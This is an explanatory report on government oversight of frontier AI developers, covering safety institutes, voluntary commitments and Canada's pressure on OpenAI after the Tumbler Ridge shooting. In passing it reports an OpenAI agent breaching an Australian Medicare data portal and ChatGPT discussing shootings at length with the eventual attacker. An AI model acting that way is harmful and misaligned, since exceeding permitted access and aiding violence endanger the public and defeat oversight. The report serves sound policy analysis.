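# Government oversight of frontier AI developers through voluntary commitments and safety institutes

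## Who is involved and what powers they have

Government oversight of frontier AI developers covers how ministers and officials find out what the most capable AI systems can do, and how they try to persuade or oblige developers to correct dangerous faults. Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images and audio. Most governments cannot order a frontier developer to change such a model or hand it over for inspection, so they depend on requests, developers' promises, and tests that developers agree to.

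Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models and advise ministers, do much of the testing. They usually have no power to compel anyone. A regulator has legal power over companies and, depending on the statute, can demand documents, carry out inspections, block a product or impose a fine. Regulators and safety institutes may hire the same scientists and run the same tests, and the difference in their powers matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, while the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) has none.

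In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated UK AI regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene after harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group credited the UK institute with world-class technical capacity but objected that its testing relies on companies' cooperation and has no link to regulatory action.

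### Requests, promises and orders

News reports on AI policy often blur a minister's request, a company's promise and a legal order, which have very different force.

A government request creates no legal duty. Suppose a chatbot user describes plans for a violent attack, and the developer bans the account but tells nobody. A minister may then call in the company's executives and ask them to lower its threshold for reporting users to the police. The executives can refuse all or part of the request without penalty, though they risk bad publicity and perhaps a future law.

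A non-binding commitment is a promise by a company to a government or the public that no court or regulator can directly enforce. A company that advertises safety tests it never ran might still face a claim for misleading its customers, but a successful claim would not necessarily make the company run the tests.

Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A more recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page text, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing",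 a fair description of the arrangement. The text refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A legal order must rest on a binding rule, meaning a legal duty whose breach can lead to an order, a penalty or a court case. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly instructs his own officials rather than AI companies. For instance, the homeland security secretary "shall" issue Binding Operational Directives to protect the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. For developers, officials are to design a voluntary framework through which companies "would be able to" give the government access to "covered frontier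 models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. These are models whose abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence pass a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a further clause, the section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Developers and their customers are still subject to ordinary law. In the same order, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing federal criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order does not create a duty tied to building or releasing a model.

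### Why governments began by asking

In 2023 governments knew too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules for it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for its institute, says that governments would need to understand the technology better before they could make effective policy and regulation. It adds that the companies' own research could not fill this gap, because developers had no common standard of quality or consistency for safety work and because only governments could run tests on national security matters, which require very sensitive knowledge.

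To understand frontier models, officials needed access to them, which the companies controlled. A developer usually keeps a closed model on its own servers, so outsiders can use the public product but cannot examine the model before release, or look inside it, unless the developer lets them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a government can download and test these models without asking. But open-weight models tend to lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tested only open-weight models would therefore tend to learn of new cyber abilities months after the leading companies' customers had them.

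Nationality adds to the difficulty. All six signatories of the White House accord are American companies, so a minister in London or Ottawa who wants something from them is usually dealing with a foreign firm. The American government may also take the firm's side. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the US testing body, includes among its tasks to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Commerce Department.)

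AI models change much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew over the previous year from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Agents have since gone far beyond that. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Officials can act in the meantime through requests and voluntary tests, which they can revise without going back to a parliament.

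These reasons fit Britain and Canada better than the United States, where most of the companies have their headquarters and where Congress could legislate for them directly. The US government makes requests as a deliberate policy. In the June order, Trump writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An American request may look like a British one, but it comes from a government that could seek much stronger powers over the company and has chosen not to.

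### The safety institutes

The UK set up the first safety institute in 2023. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, it was the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the models were much quicker.

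In early 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to the OECD, widened its remit to cover AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that the business department took AI growth and infrastructure, that the culture department took cyber security and oversight of the tech sector, and that some policy areas had still not been assigned to a department in September. At the end of November the institute's website still named the abolished department as its parent. The move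 brought the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it no new power over companies. Its directors addressed an open letter to him in November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). By late 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an order that Trump signed on the day of the accord. The order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The US centre, as this report calls it, makes voluntary agreements with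 developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The June order gave the classified assessment of models' cyber abilities to other officials, with the National Security Agency in the deciding role.

Canada created its AI safety institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes the institute as working mainly through partners. It conducts one stream of research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds academics, and another through the government's National Research Council. To work with industry, it relies on partnerships, including a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere.

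| Country | Founded | Name | Parent or host | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | No |
| US | Announced November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, Department of Commerce | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No |
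| Japan | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute (founding name) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None at founding |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute (founding name) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | None at founding |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute (founding name) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None at founding |
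| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None at founding |

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. The US centre was known as CAISI from June 2025 until its latest renaming, and the Canadian institute has the same abbreviation. The US centre is now CAISSI, with a second S, but its older publications keep the earlier form. Both the British and the American bodies have also used "AISI".

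Without a power to compel developers, an institute depends on what they agree to share. They may let it do pre-release testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the company offers it to the public. How much a test can find depends partly on the access level, or how much of the model and its surroundings the tester may use. This ranges from only the public product to the internal weights and documents. The UK institute advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, so voluntary cooperation can provide a good deal of access, but the developer can still withdraw it.

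### Developer safety frameworks

Companies have also published their own rules, called developer safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

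Many of these policies have an "if-then" structure, in which the company commits to a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The precaution is often a safeguard, a measure that stops a model or its users from causing harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter or an account ban. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

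In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for more safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies deserve credit for this caution, but under a voluntary framework the developer itself chooses the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and decides which safeguards are enough. It can also change the terms. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

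Ministers typically press a company to act, often after harm has occurred, and the company responds with a commitment. If the commitment includes access to a model, a safety institute can test the model and report the results to the developer, ministers and sometimes the public. The developer then decides what to fix. If ministers find that too little has changed, they can press the company again or ask their parliament for a law.

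## Pressing a company after a harm

For much of 2026, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to explain why it had not warned police about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting. No Canadian law required the warning, so ministers relied on meetings, public criticism, requests for information and the threat of new legislation. OpenAI's main written reply is public, so readers can compare what ministers asked for with what they got.

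### OpenAI's decision in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break the company's rules on violence. Human reviewers banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision eight months later in a letter to the Canadian government. She wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referring a user to the police.

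Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, pointed out that each AI company sets this standard for itself (CFJC Today, *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026). Some people proposed a legal duty to report in 2021, when the federal government was considering an online safety law, but the government did not act on the idea after significant pushback. OpenAI staff disagreed about the account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

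On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

The next day, OpenAI staff met a representative of the British Columbia government in a meeting arranged weeks earlier to discuss a possible office in Canada. A day later, the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, and provincial officials put it in touch. The province said in a statement quoted by Global News that OpenAI "did not inform any member of government" that it might have evidence about the shootings. The public learned of the banned account from the Wall Street Journal on 20 February.

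David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, gave OpenAI some credit for going to the police. "They didn't try to cover it up after the fact," he said in Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), though he called the earlier failure to report "a colossal, horrific mistake".

### The meeting of 24 February

Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, summoned senior OpenAI staff to Ottawa to explain the company's safety procedures and how it decides when to involve the police. The ministers for public safety, justice and culture joined him.

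He did not ask what the shooter had written or what ChatGPT had replied. Before the meeting he told reporters that he did not know the details of the posts and was not seeking them, because the police were conducting a criminal investigation. A reporter asked Sean Fraser, the justice minister, how the government could tell whether anything needed to change without knowing the facts. Fraser replied that the police were gathering that information and that "there may be an opportunity to review what specifically took place". The ministers had a sound legal reason for this restraint, but it meant they discussed the company's judgement without seeing the material it had assessed.

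After the meeting, Solomon said that OpenAI had presented no "substantial new safety measures". The company confirmed that it was cooperating with the RCMP and said it would return with more concrete proposals. Solomon also said he expected companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). He did not define a credible warning sign, the question on which OpenAI's reviewers had decided against calling the police.

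Ministers then publicly criticized OpenAI. The next morning, Solomon told reporters that "of course a failure" had occurred (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Solomon told BetaKit that the shooting had not changed the government's approach to regulating AI, but that "the urgency has changed".

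OpenAI had some reason to doubt that a law would come soon. The government had introduced an online harms bill in 2024 that never passed, and was still preparing a replacement. A duty to report users is also difficult to draft. Eby wanted a national threshold that would bind every AI company and protect companies from privacy complaints when they reported someone. Laidlaw agreed that a reporting duty should be considered. She thought police should hear of serious threats even when an attack did not seem imminent, but warned that a duty to pass on every suspicion would overwhelm them and was "just not workable".

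Others disagreed about whether chatbots should have such a duty at all. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* that a lower, mandatory standard could harm privacy. He said people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw chatbots as little different. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Unlike an email service, a chatbot replies to the writer and may encourage them. Her point supports closer monitoring of chatbots but leaves open Laidlaw's question of where to set the threshold.

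### OpenAI's letter of 26 February

O'Leary's letter reached Solomon two days after the meeting. The timing suggests that the public criticism helped, though the company had already said it would come back with proposals. In the letter, O'Leary made commitments under four headings.

The first concerned the referral threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The new criteria allowed for users who might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under them, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if it had discovered the account today. The company promised to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and to look at how open it was about its reports to police.

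Second, OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. O'Leary described this as a response to the ministers' request, so it is the clearest gain from the meeting. It would speed up a referral once the company had decided to make one, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, when the reviewers decided against making one.

The third commitment was to direct users in distress to help in their country or region, such as a helpline. The fourth was to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. Here O'Leary disclosed that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. It had passed the account to the police. The company also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

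OpenAI made the most important change in the letter, the revision of its criteria, months before the meeting, so it was not a concession to ministers. The revision also came before the shooting, since "several months" puts it well before 10 February. If the company had reviewed its old bans at that time, it might have referred this account to the police before the attack. O'Leary did not write that the company had reviewed them, or promise that it would.

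She also gave no dates for the commitments, though she called them "immediate". She did not say when the police contacts would be in place, how often OpenAI would reassess its thresholds, or how outsiders could tell whether its detection of returning users had improved.

Solomon replied publicly the next day that the company had not provided "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". He wanted to know how human reviewers reach their decisions, apply the threshold and weigh privacy against public safety, and whether they take account of Canadian conditions. He would put these questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the following week, and would also meet other AI companies. The government also warned that it could bring about change through legislation, Reuters reported in *Canadian minister to meet with OpenAI's Altman to discuss safety measures*.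 Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge".

Solomon had identified the letter's main weakness, but he asked for explanations, and a company can explain a procedure fully without agreeing to change it. Any plan he requested would have been easier to judge if he had also listed what it must contain, such as a completion date for each commitment and the number of referrals to Canadian police.

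### The call with Sam Altman on 4 March

Solomon and Altman spoke by video. Solomon said in a statement afterwards that he had asked OpenAI to take several actions and that Altman had agreed. BetaKit pointed out at the time that most of these actions were already in O'Leary's letter.

| Subject | OpenAI's letter, 26 February | Solomon's statement, 4 March | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with police | Direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement | A direct point of contact with the RCMP | Nothing of substance |
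| Users in distress | Direct them to local help | Direct them to local help | Nothing |
| Canadian expertise | Work with the government and experts on referral criteria | Assess how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing high-risk cases | A possible role in individual cases |
| Repeat offenders | Strengthen detection | Provide a full report on the new detection systems | The report |
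| Old cases | No commitment | Review previously flagged cases and report any missed ones to the RCMP | The whole item |
| Outside examination | No commitment | Solomon will ask the Canadian institute to examine OpenAI's model | The whole item, though the minister was the one making the promise |

The review of old cases was the most valuable addition because it addressed the gap the letter had exposed. If OpenAI's old criteria had missed one dangerous user, they could have missed others. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, wrote that the request covered every message the company had flagged in the past year.

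The public evidence that OpenAI accepted this request comes from Solomon, who said Altman had told him the reassessment was already under way. A company spokesperson told BetaKit about stronger referral criteria and more attention to "country and community context", but did not specifically confirm that OpenAI would apply its new standards to old cases. OpenAI also declined to comment on the request to Osman. The company may well have been carrying out the review, but without a statement from OpenAI itself, nobody outside could hold it to a particular period, set of cases or completion date.

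Solomon's accounts of OpenAI's promise about Canadian experts also varied in strength. He said Altman had agreed to let them into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate future threats, according to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In his written statement, the company had committed only to "assess how they would include" such experts, a promise it could keep by considering the idea and rejecting it.

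The call still had some value because the chief executive personally repeated commitments that a vice-president had made, so dropping them would do more damage to the company's reputation. Solomon also obtained a promise of a report, but he announced no date for it and did not say whether it would be made public.

Separately, British Columbia's chief coroner announced on 3 March an inquest into the shootings that would consider the role of AI. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said she hoped OpenAI would take part and share what it knew, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

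### What Solomon asked the Canadian institute to do

News outlets differed on the task Solomon had set the Canadian institute. BetaKit reported that the institute would examine OpenAI's forthcoming report on detecting high-risk users. Osman wrote that it would assess the company's new safety protocols. The Canadian Press, in a story carried by Global News, reported that the institute would examine the company's model.

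The institute's task in March was to examine OpenAI's model. Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, quoted Solomon's statement at length in a Tumbler Ridge newspaper. Solomon said he would ask the institute "to examine OpenAI's model and provide expert technical advice to my office". He listed the company's report separately, as something OpenAI would provide.

The institute could test the model to find out how ChatGPT responds to someone who talks about killing people. It could read OpenAI's report to learn how the company describes its systems for finding such users, and the protocols to learn what rules human reviewers follow when they decide whether to call the police. Ministers had complained since February about the reviewers' decision, and a test of the model alone would have revealed nothing about it. Solomon may have used "model" loosely, which would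 have left both the institute and OpenAI to work out what he had asked for.

The institute also had little obvious preparation for the job. The briefing note that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote before the shooting listed 10 research grants, on subjects such as misinformation, and 13 government-directed projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents. The institute had also tested models jointly with its foreign counterparts. None of the work in the note involved inspecting how a company deals with dangerous users.

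On 10 April, Solomon described the task differently, telling a Liberal Party convention that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he promised, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. He also recalled telling the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down".

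Twenty days later, Solomon told reporters that the process was not finished and that the institute was working out which information OpenAI would hand over, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He indicated that the two sides were still negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms, and described their progress as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". These remarks are hard to reconcile with full access on 10 April. The institute may have received some documents early and then asked for more, or Solomon may have overstated what it had. In either case, OpenAI could negotiate over what the institute would see because the institute had no power to demand it.

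At the same event, Solomon made new rules depend on this process, saying that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate" and that "hard cases make bad laws". The caution is reasonable, because a badly drafted reporting duty could easily flood the police with reports or expose innocent users, but it also weakened his position. In February he had used the threat of legislation to get information from OpenAI. Now he wanted the information before legislating, so a company that disliked regulation would have had less reason to hurry.

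Solomon admitted that he still did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", which was essentially what he had set out to learn nine weeks earlier. Marc Miller, the culture minister leading work on the online harms bill, said people tended to blame AI alone for what was "fundamentally a human error", since software had flagged the user and people had decided not to call the police. The government had not yet decided whether the bill would cover chatbots.

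By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the institute had completed its report. The result of OpenAI's review of old cases, including how many users it had referred to the RCMP, was not public either.

### The chats become public

On 24 September the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of what the shooter and ChatGPT had written to each other. Its national affairs editor, Mark Follman, had reviewed significant portions of the chat history from both accounts. He reported that the chatbot had sometimes refused to engage but had also discussed shootings at length, including the effect of a shotgun in a classroom. He said OpenAI had declined to answer several rounds of detailed questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. O'Leary had not addressed that question in her letter.

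Solomon's office responded the next day that he had not previously known of the specific conversations and that the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). A magazine editor had seen more of the evidence than the minister had, seven months after Solomon first summoned the company.

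Ministers were partly responsible for this. Out of respect for the police investigation, they had chosen not to ask for the chats. OpenAI had given the second account to the police, so it does not follow that the company hid the conversations from the authorities. The government could still have asked for a confidential briefing on how ChatGPT had behaved, or asked the police what they could safely share with the institute.

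Follman's article also shifted the dispute to what ChatGPT had told the user. Since February, ministers had concentrated on why OpenAI had not reported her. In the February letter, O'Leary had dealt with ChatGPT's replies only briefly, writing that the models "should respond appropriately" to users in distress or pursuing prohibited behaviour. Better police referrals would not correct a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack. The institute could have tested for that fault if it had carried out the task as Solomon worded it in his March statement.

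Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the magazine article within five days, saying on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, noted that it was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill the government had already proposed or a separate law.

### How Australia and India applied pressure

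In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with limited supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

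A public rebuke like this can embarrass a company and prepare voters for a new law, but it cannot recover the three months in which officials might have been checking what the agent had reached. In Canada, OpenAI contacted the police within two days of the shooting, although it did not inform the provincial officials it was meeting with. For a government in Australia's position, the most useful request is a deadline for reporting future incidents, with a named office to receive the reports. A general promise to do better would again let the company decide when an incident was serious enough to report.

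On 2 January 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent the social network X a formal notice under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and its rules. X's users were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women. The ministry told X to review Grok, remove unlawful material and report within 72 hours on what it had done. Section 79 of the act protects platforms that meet certain duties from liability for what their users post, and the ministry warned X that it could lose this protection.

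X therefore knew when its answer was due and what it might lose by not answering. In Canada, Fraser told OpenAI to change quickly or face legislation, but he set no public deadline and had no existing penalty to threaten. A penalty would have required a new law, which Parliament might have rejected or weakened.

The Indian notice would be hard to apply to the Canadian case. It depended on X's legal position as a platform that carries its users' posts, and anyone could see the offending images. The conversations before Tumbler Ridge were private, so a rule about public posts would probably not have established when OpenAI should report them to the police. A 72-hour deadline also gives a company enough time to remove images and list what it removed, but hardly enough to re-examine a year of flagged conversations properly.

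Ministers without such a statute still have several options. A private meeting is useful for learning how a company works and for making small practical requests, such as the one for police contacts that OpenAI agreed to. Public criticism can speed up a reply, but it encourages the company to offer something that will look good in the news. A written request with a deadline produces a document that officials can check line by line, and everyone can see if the company misses the deadline. Asking for a report works well when the company needs time to investigate a question, provided the request specifies what the report must contain and who will receive it. Threatening legislation is the strongest option, but the threat weakens each time a minister repeats it without publishing a draft or a date.

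### Signs that pressure is failing

Repeated promises are an early warning sign. Officials can detect them by comparing each new announcement with the previous one, as in the table above, and crossing out whatever appears in both. Some repetition is harmless, since a company may only be confirming what it has already agreed to. It becomes a problem when a minister presents old promises as the result of a new meeting, because the public then believes there has been progress and the pressure on the company eases.

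A lack of dates is easier to spot. If a company promises only "immediate" or "ongoing" action, no one can say that it is late. The government's own tasks need dates too. In March, Solomon could have said when he expected the institute's advice and what he would do if OpenAI had not given the institute enough access by then.

Another sign is that no outsider has the job of checking. OpenAI was to review its own past decisions and write the report on its own detection systems. The institute might have checked this work, but the minister announced its role before the two sides had agreed on what it could see. A verifier needs the company's written agreement on access, and officials should take silence from the company as seriously as a refusal. When a spokesperson will not repeat a minister's description of a promise, the minister should assume the company understands the promise more narrowly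 and ask for its version in writing.

Ministers should also notice when they learn important facts from the press. The Wall Street Journal revealed the banned account and Mother Jones revealed the conversations. Journalists will sometimes be first even when a government is doing its job well, because sources may talk to them and officials must respect police investigations. But if an article contains the answer to a question that ministers have been asking for months, their requests have not worked. If they never asked the question, as with the September article, they need to change what they ask for.

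## Writing commitments that can be checked, and checking them

A commitment is checkable if someone outside the company can tell, on a known date, whether the company has kept it. Few of the promises that AI companies have made to governments meet this test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on their promises of 2023. The eight commitments had no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the paper had to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions.

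### The parts of a checkable commitment

A complete commitment states who will act, what they will do and by when. It also specifies the standard they must meet, the evidence they will provide, who will verify it and what happens if they fail. Many pledges cover only the first few of these. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December 2026 the six companies behind the White House accord each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

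| Part | Auditor pledge in the White House's list of deadlines |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Each of the six companies |
| Action | Hire an external auditor |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Standard | None |
| Evidence | None |
| Verifier | None |
| Consequence of failure | None |

In January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But a company could keep this pledge by hiring a small consultancy to spend a week on its paperwork, because the list does not cover what the auditor must examine or when the audit must end.

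It is hard to tell who must act when many companies sign the same text. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments gave the same duties to companies in different businesses, so firms that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights. They recommend writing each commitment for particular companies or for one layer of the industry.

The action a developer commits to should be one that outsiders can observe, such as publishing a document, appointing an officer or opening a telephone line. Vague terms such as "strengthening" a system or "working towards" a goal could describe almost any activity.

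Standards need the most care, because a badly chosen target can cause harm. If OpenAI promised to refer more users to the police, it could keep that promise by reporting harmless people. A better standard would limit both reports of harmless people and failures to report dangerous ones, and would include the method for counting these mistakes.

Evidence is of little use without a verifier, since nobody at the ministry that receives a company's log may have the time or skill to read it. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they did for each one and whether they changed anything because of it. If publication would expose security measures, the company can show the verifier the details in confidence and publish only the result.

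A voluntary commitment cannot carry a fine, but the company can agree to admit a failure publicly or repeat a failed test. The government can also announce in advance how it will respond to a broken commitment, such as by publishing a draft law.

Precise commitments also have drawbacks. Voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a detailed standard written too early could commit companies to a poor one. A company may also refuse to sign a text with firm numbers. Officials can reduce both problems by first agreeing with the company on what it will measure, then setting a target once they have the first results.

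### Rewriting two of OpenAI's pledges

In her February letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that OpenAI could pass on information "expeditiously" when it referred a user. The pledge specifies an actor and an action but no deadline, evidence, verifier or consequence, and "expeditiously" could mean within an hour or within a week. Solomon's March statement identified the police force as the RCMP.

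A checkable version might read:

> By 31 March 2026, OpenAI will give the RCMP a telephone line staffed day and night by employees who can make and explain referrals. OpenAI will send the RCMP each referral about a user in Canada within two hours of deciding to make it. Every three months, OpenAI will send the Canadian institute a log, without users' names, of when it made each decision to refer and when it contacted the RCMP. The institute will compare the log with police records and a sample of OpenAI's case files, then publish the number of referrals and the number that arrived late. OpenAI will explain any late referral to the minister in writing within 14 days.

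The two-hour limit is only an example, and the police might prefer a different limit. The institute needs the case files because police records show when a referral arrived but not when OpenAI decided to make it. Even this version measures only speed. A log with no referrals could mean that no Canadian user was dangerous or that OpenAI's referral threshold was too high.

O'Leary's pledge on people who return after a ban is harder to make checkable. She wrote that OpenAI would strengthen its detection systems and give priority to finding "the highest risk offenders". She gave no figure for how well the systems already worked, so almost any software update would keep the promise. A count of the people OpenAI catches would not help much, because it could rise when detection improves or when more banned users come back. The company also cannot count the people it misses, since it does not know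 who they are.

Planted accounts would get round this problem:

> By 30 June 2026, OpenAI will let a tester approved by the Canadian institute open 200 accounts and break the rules on violence until OpenAI bans them. The tester will then try to return under new identities, using methods agreed with the institute. The staff who run the detection system will not know which accounts belong to the test. OpenAI will publish the share of returning accounts it caught within seven days. It will also check a random sample of its real matches and publish how many wrongly linked different people. By 31 December 2026, it will repeat the test and halve the share it missed, without raising its rate of wrong matches. If it fails, it will publish a plan to fix the fault within 30 days and repeat the test within 90.

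The target is relative because nobody outside OpenAI knows the starting point. The limit on wrong matches protects people such as relatives who share a computer with a banned user. This version would make only the results public, since OpenAI might reasonably object that publishing its detection methods would help people evade them.

In March, Sam Altman promised Solomon a report on detection. The report would be useful evidence of what OpenAI had built, but the institute would still need test results to judge whether the detection worked.

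### Referral thresholds and false alarms

A company will fail to report some dangerous users and will report some harmless ones, whatever referral threshold it chooses. If it lowers the threshold, it will miss fewer dangerous users but report more harmless ones.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a chatbot has 10 million users and that 10 of them are planning violence. An automated detector catches 99% of those 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. On average it will catch 9.9 of the planners. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,990 users, or about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is planning violence is therefore:

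9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.99) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The detector has a low error rate, but harmless users outnumber the planners by about a million to one, so catching all 10 planners would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless user in a million. O'Leary reports that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. At that scale, this detector's error rate would produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

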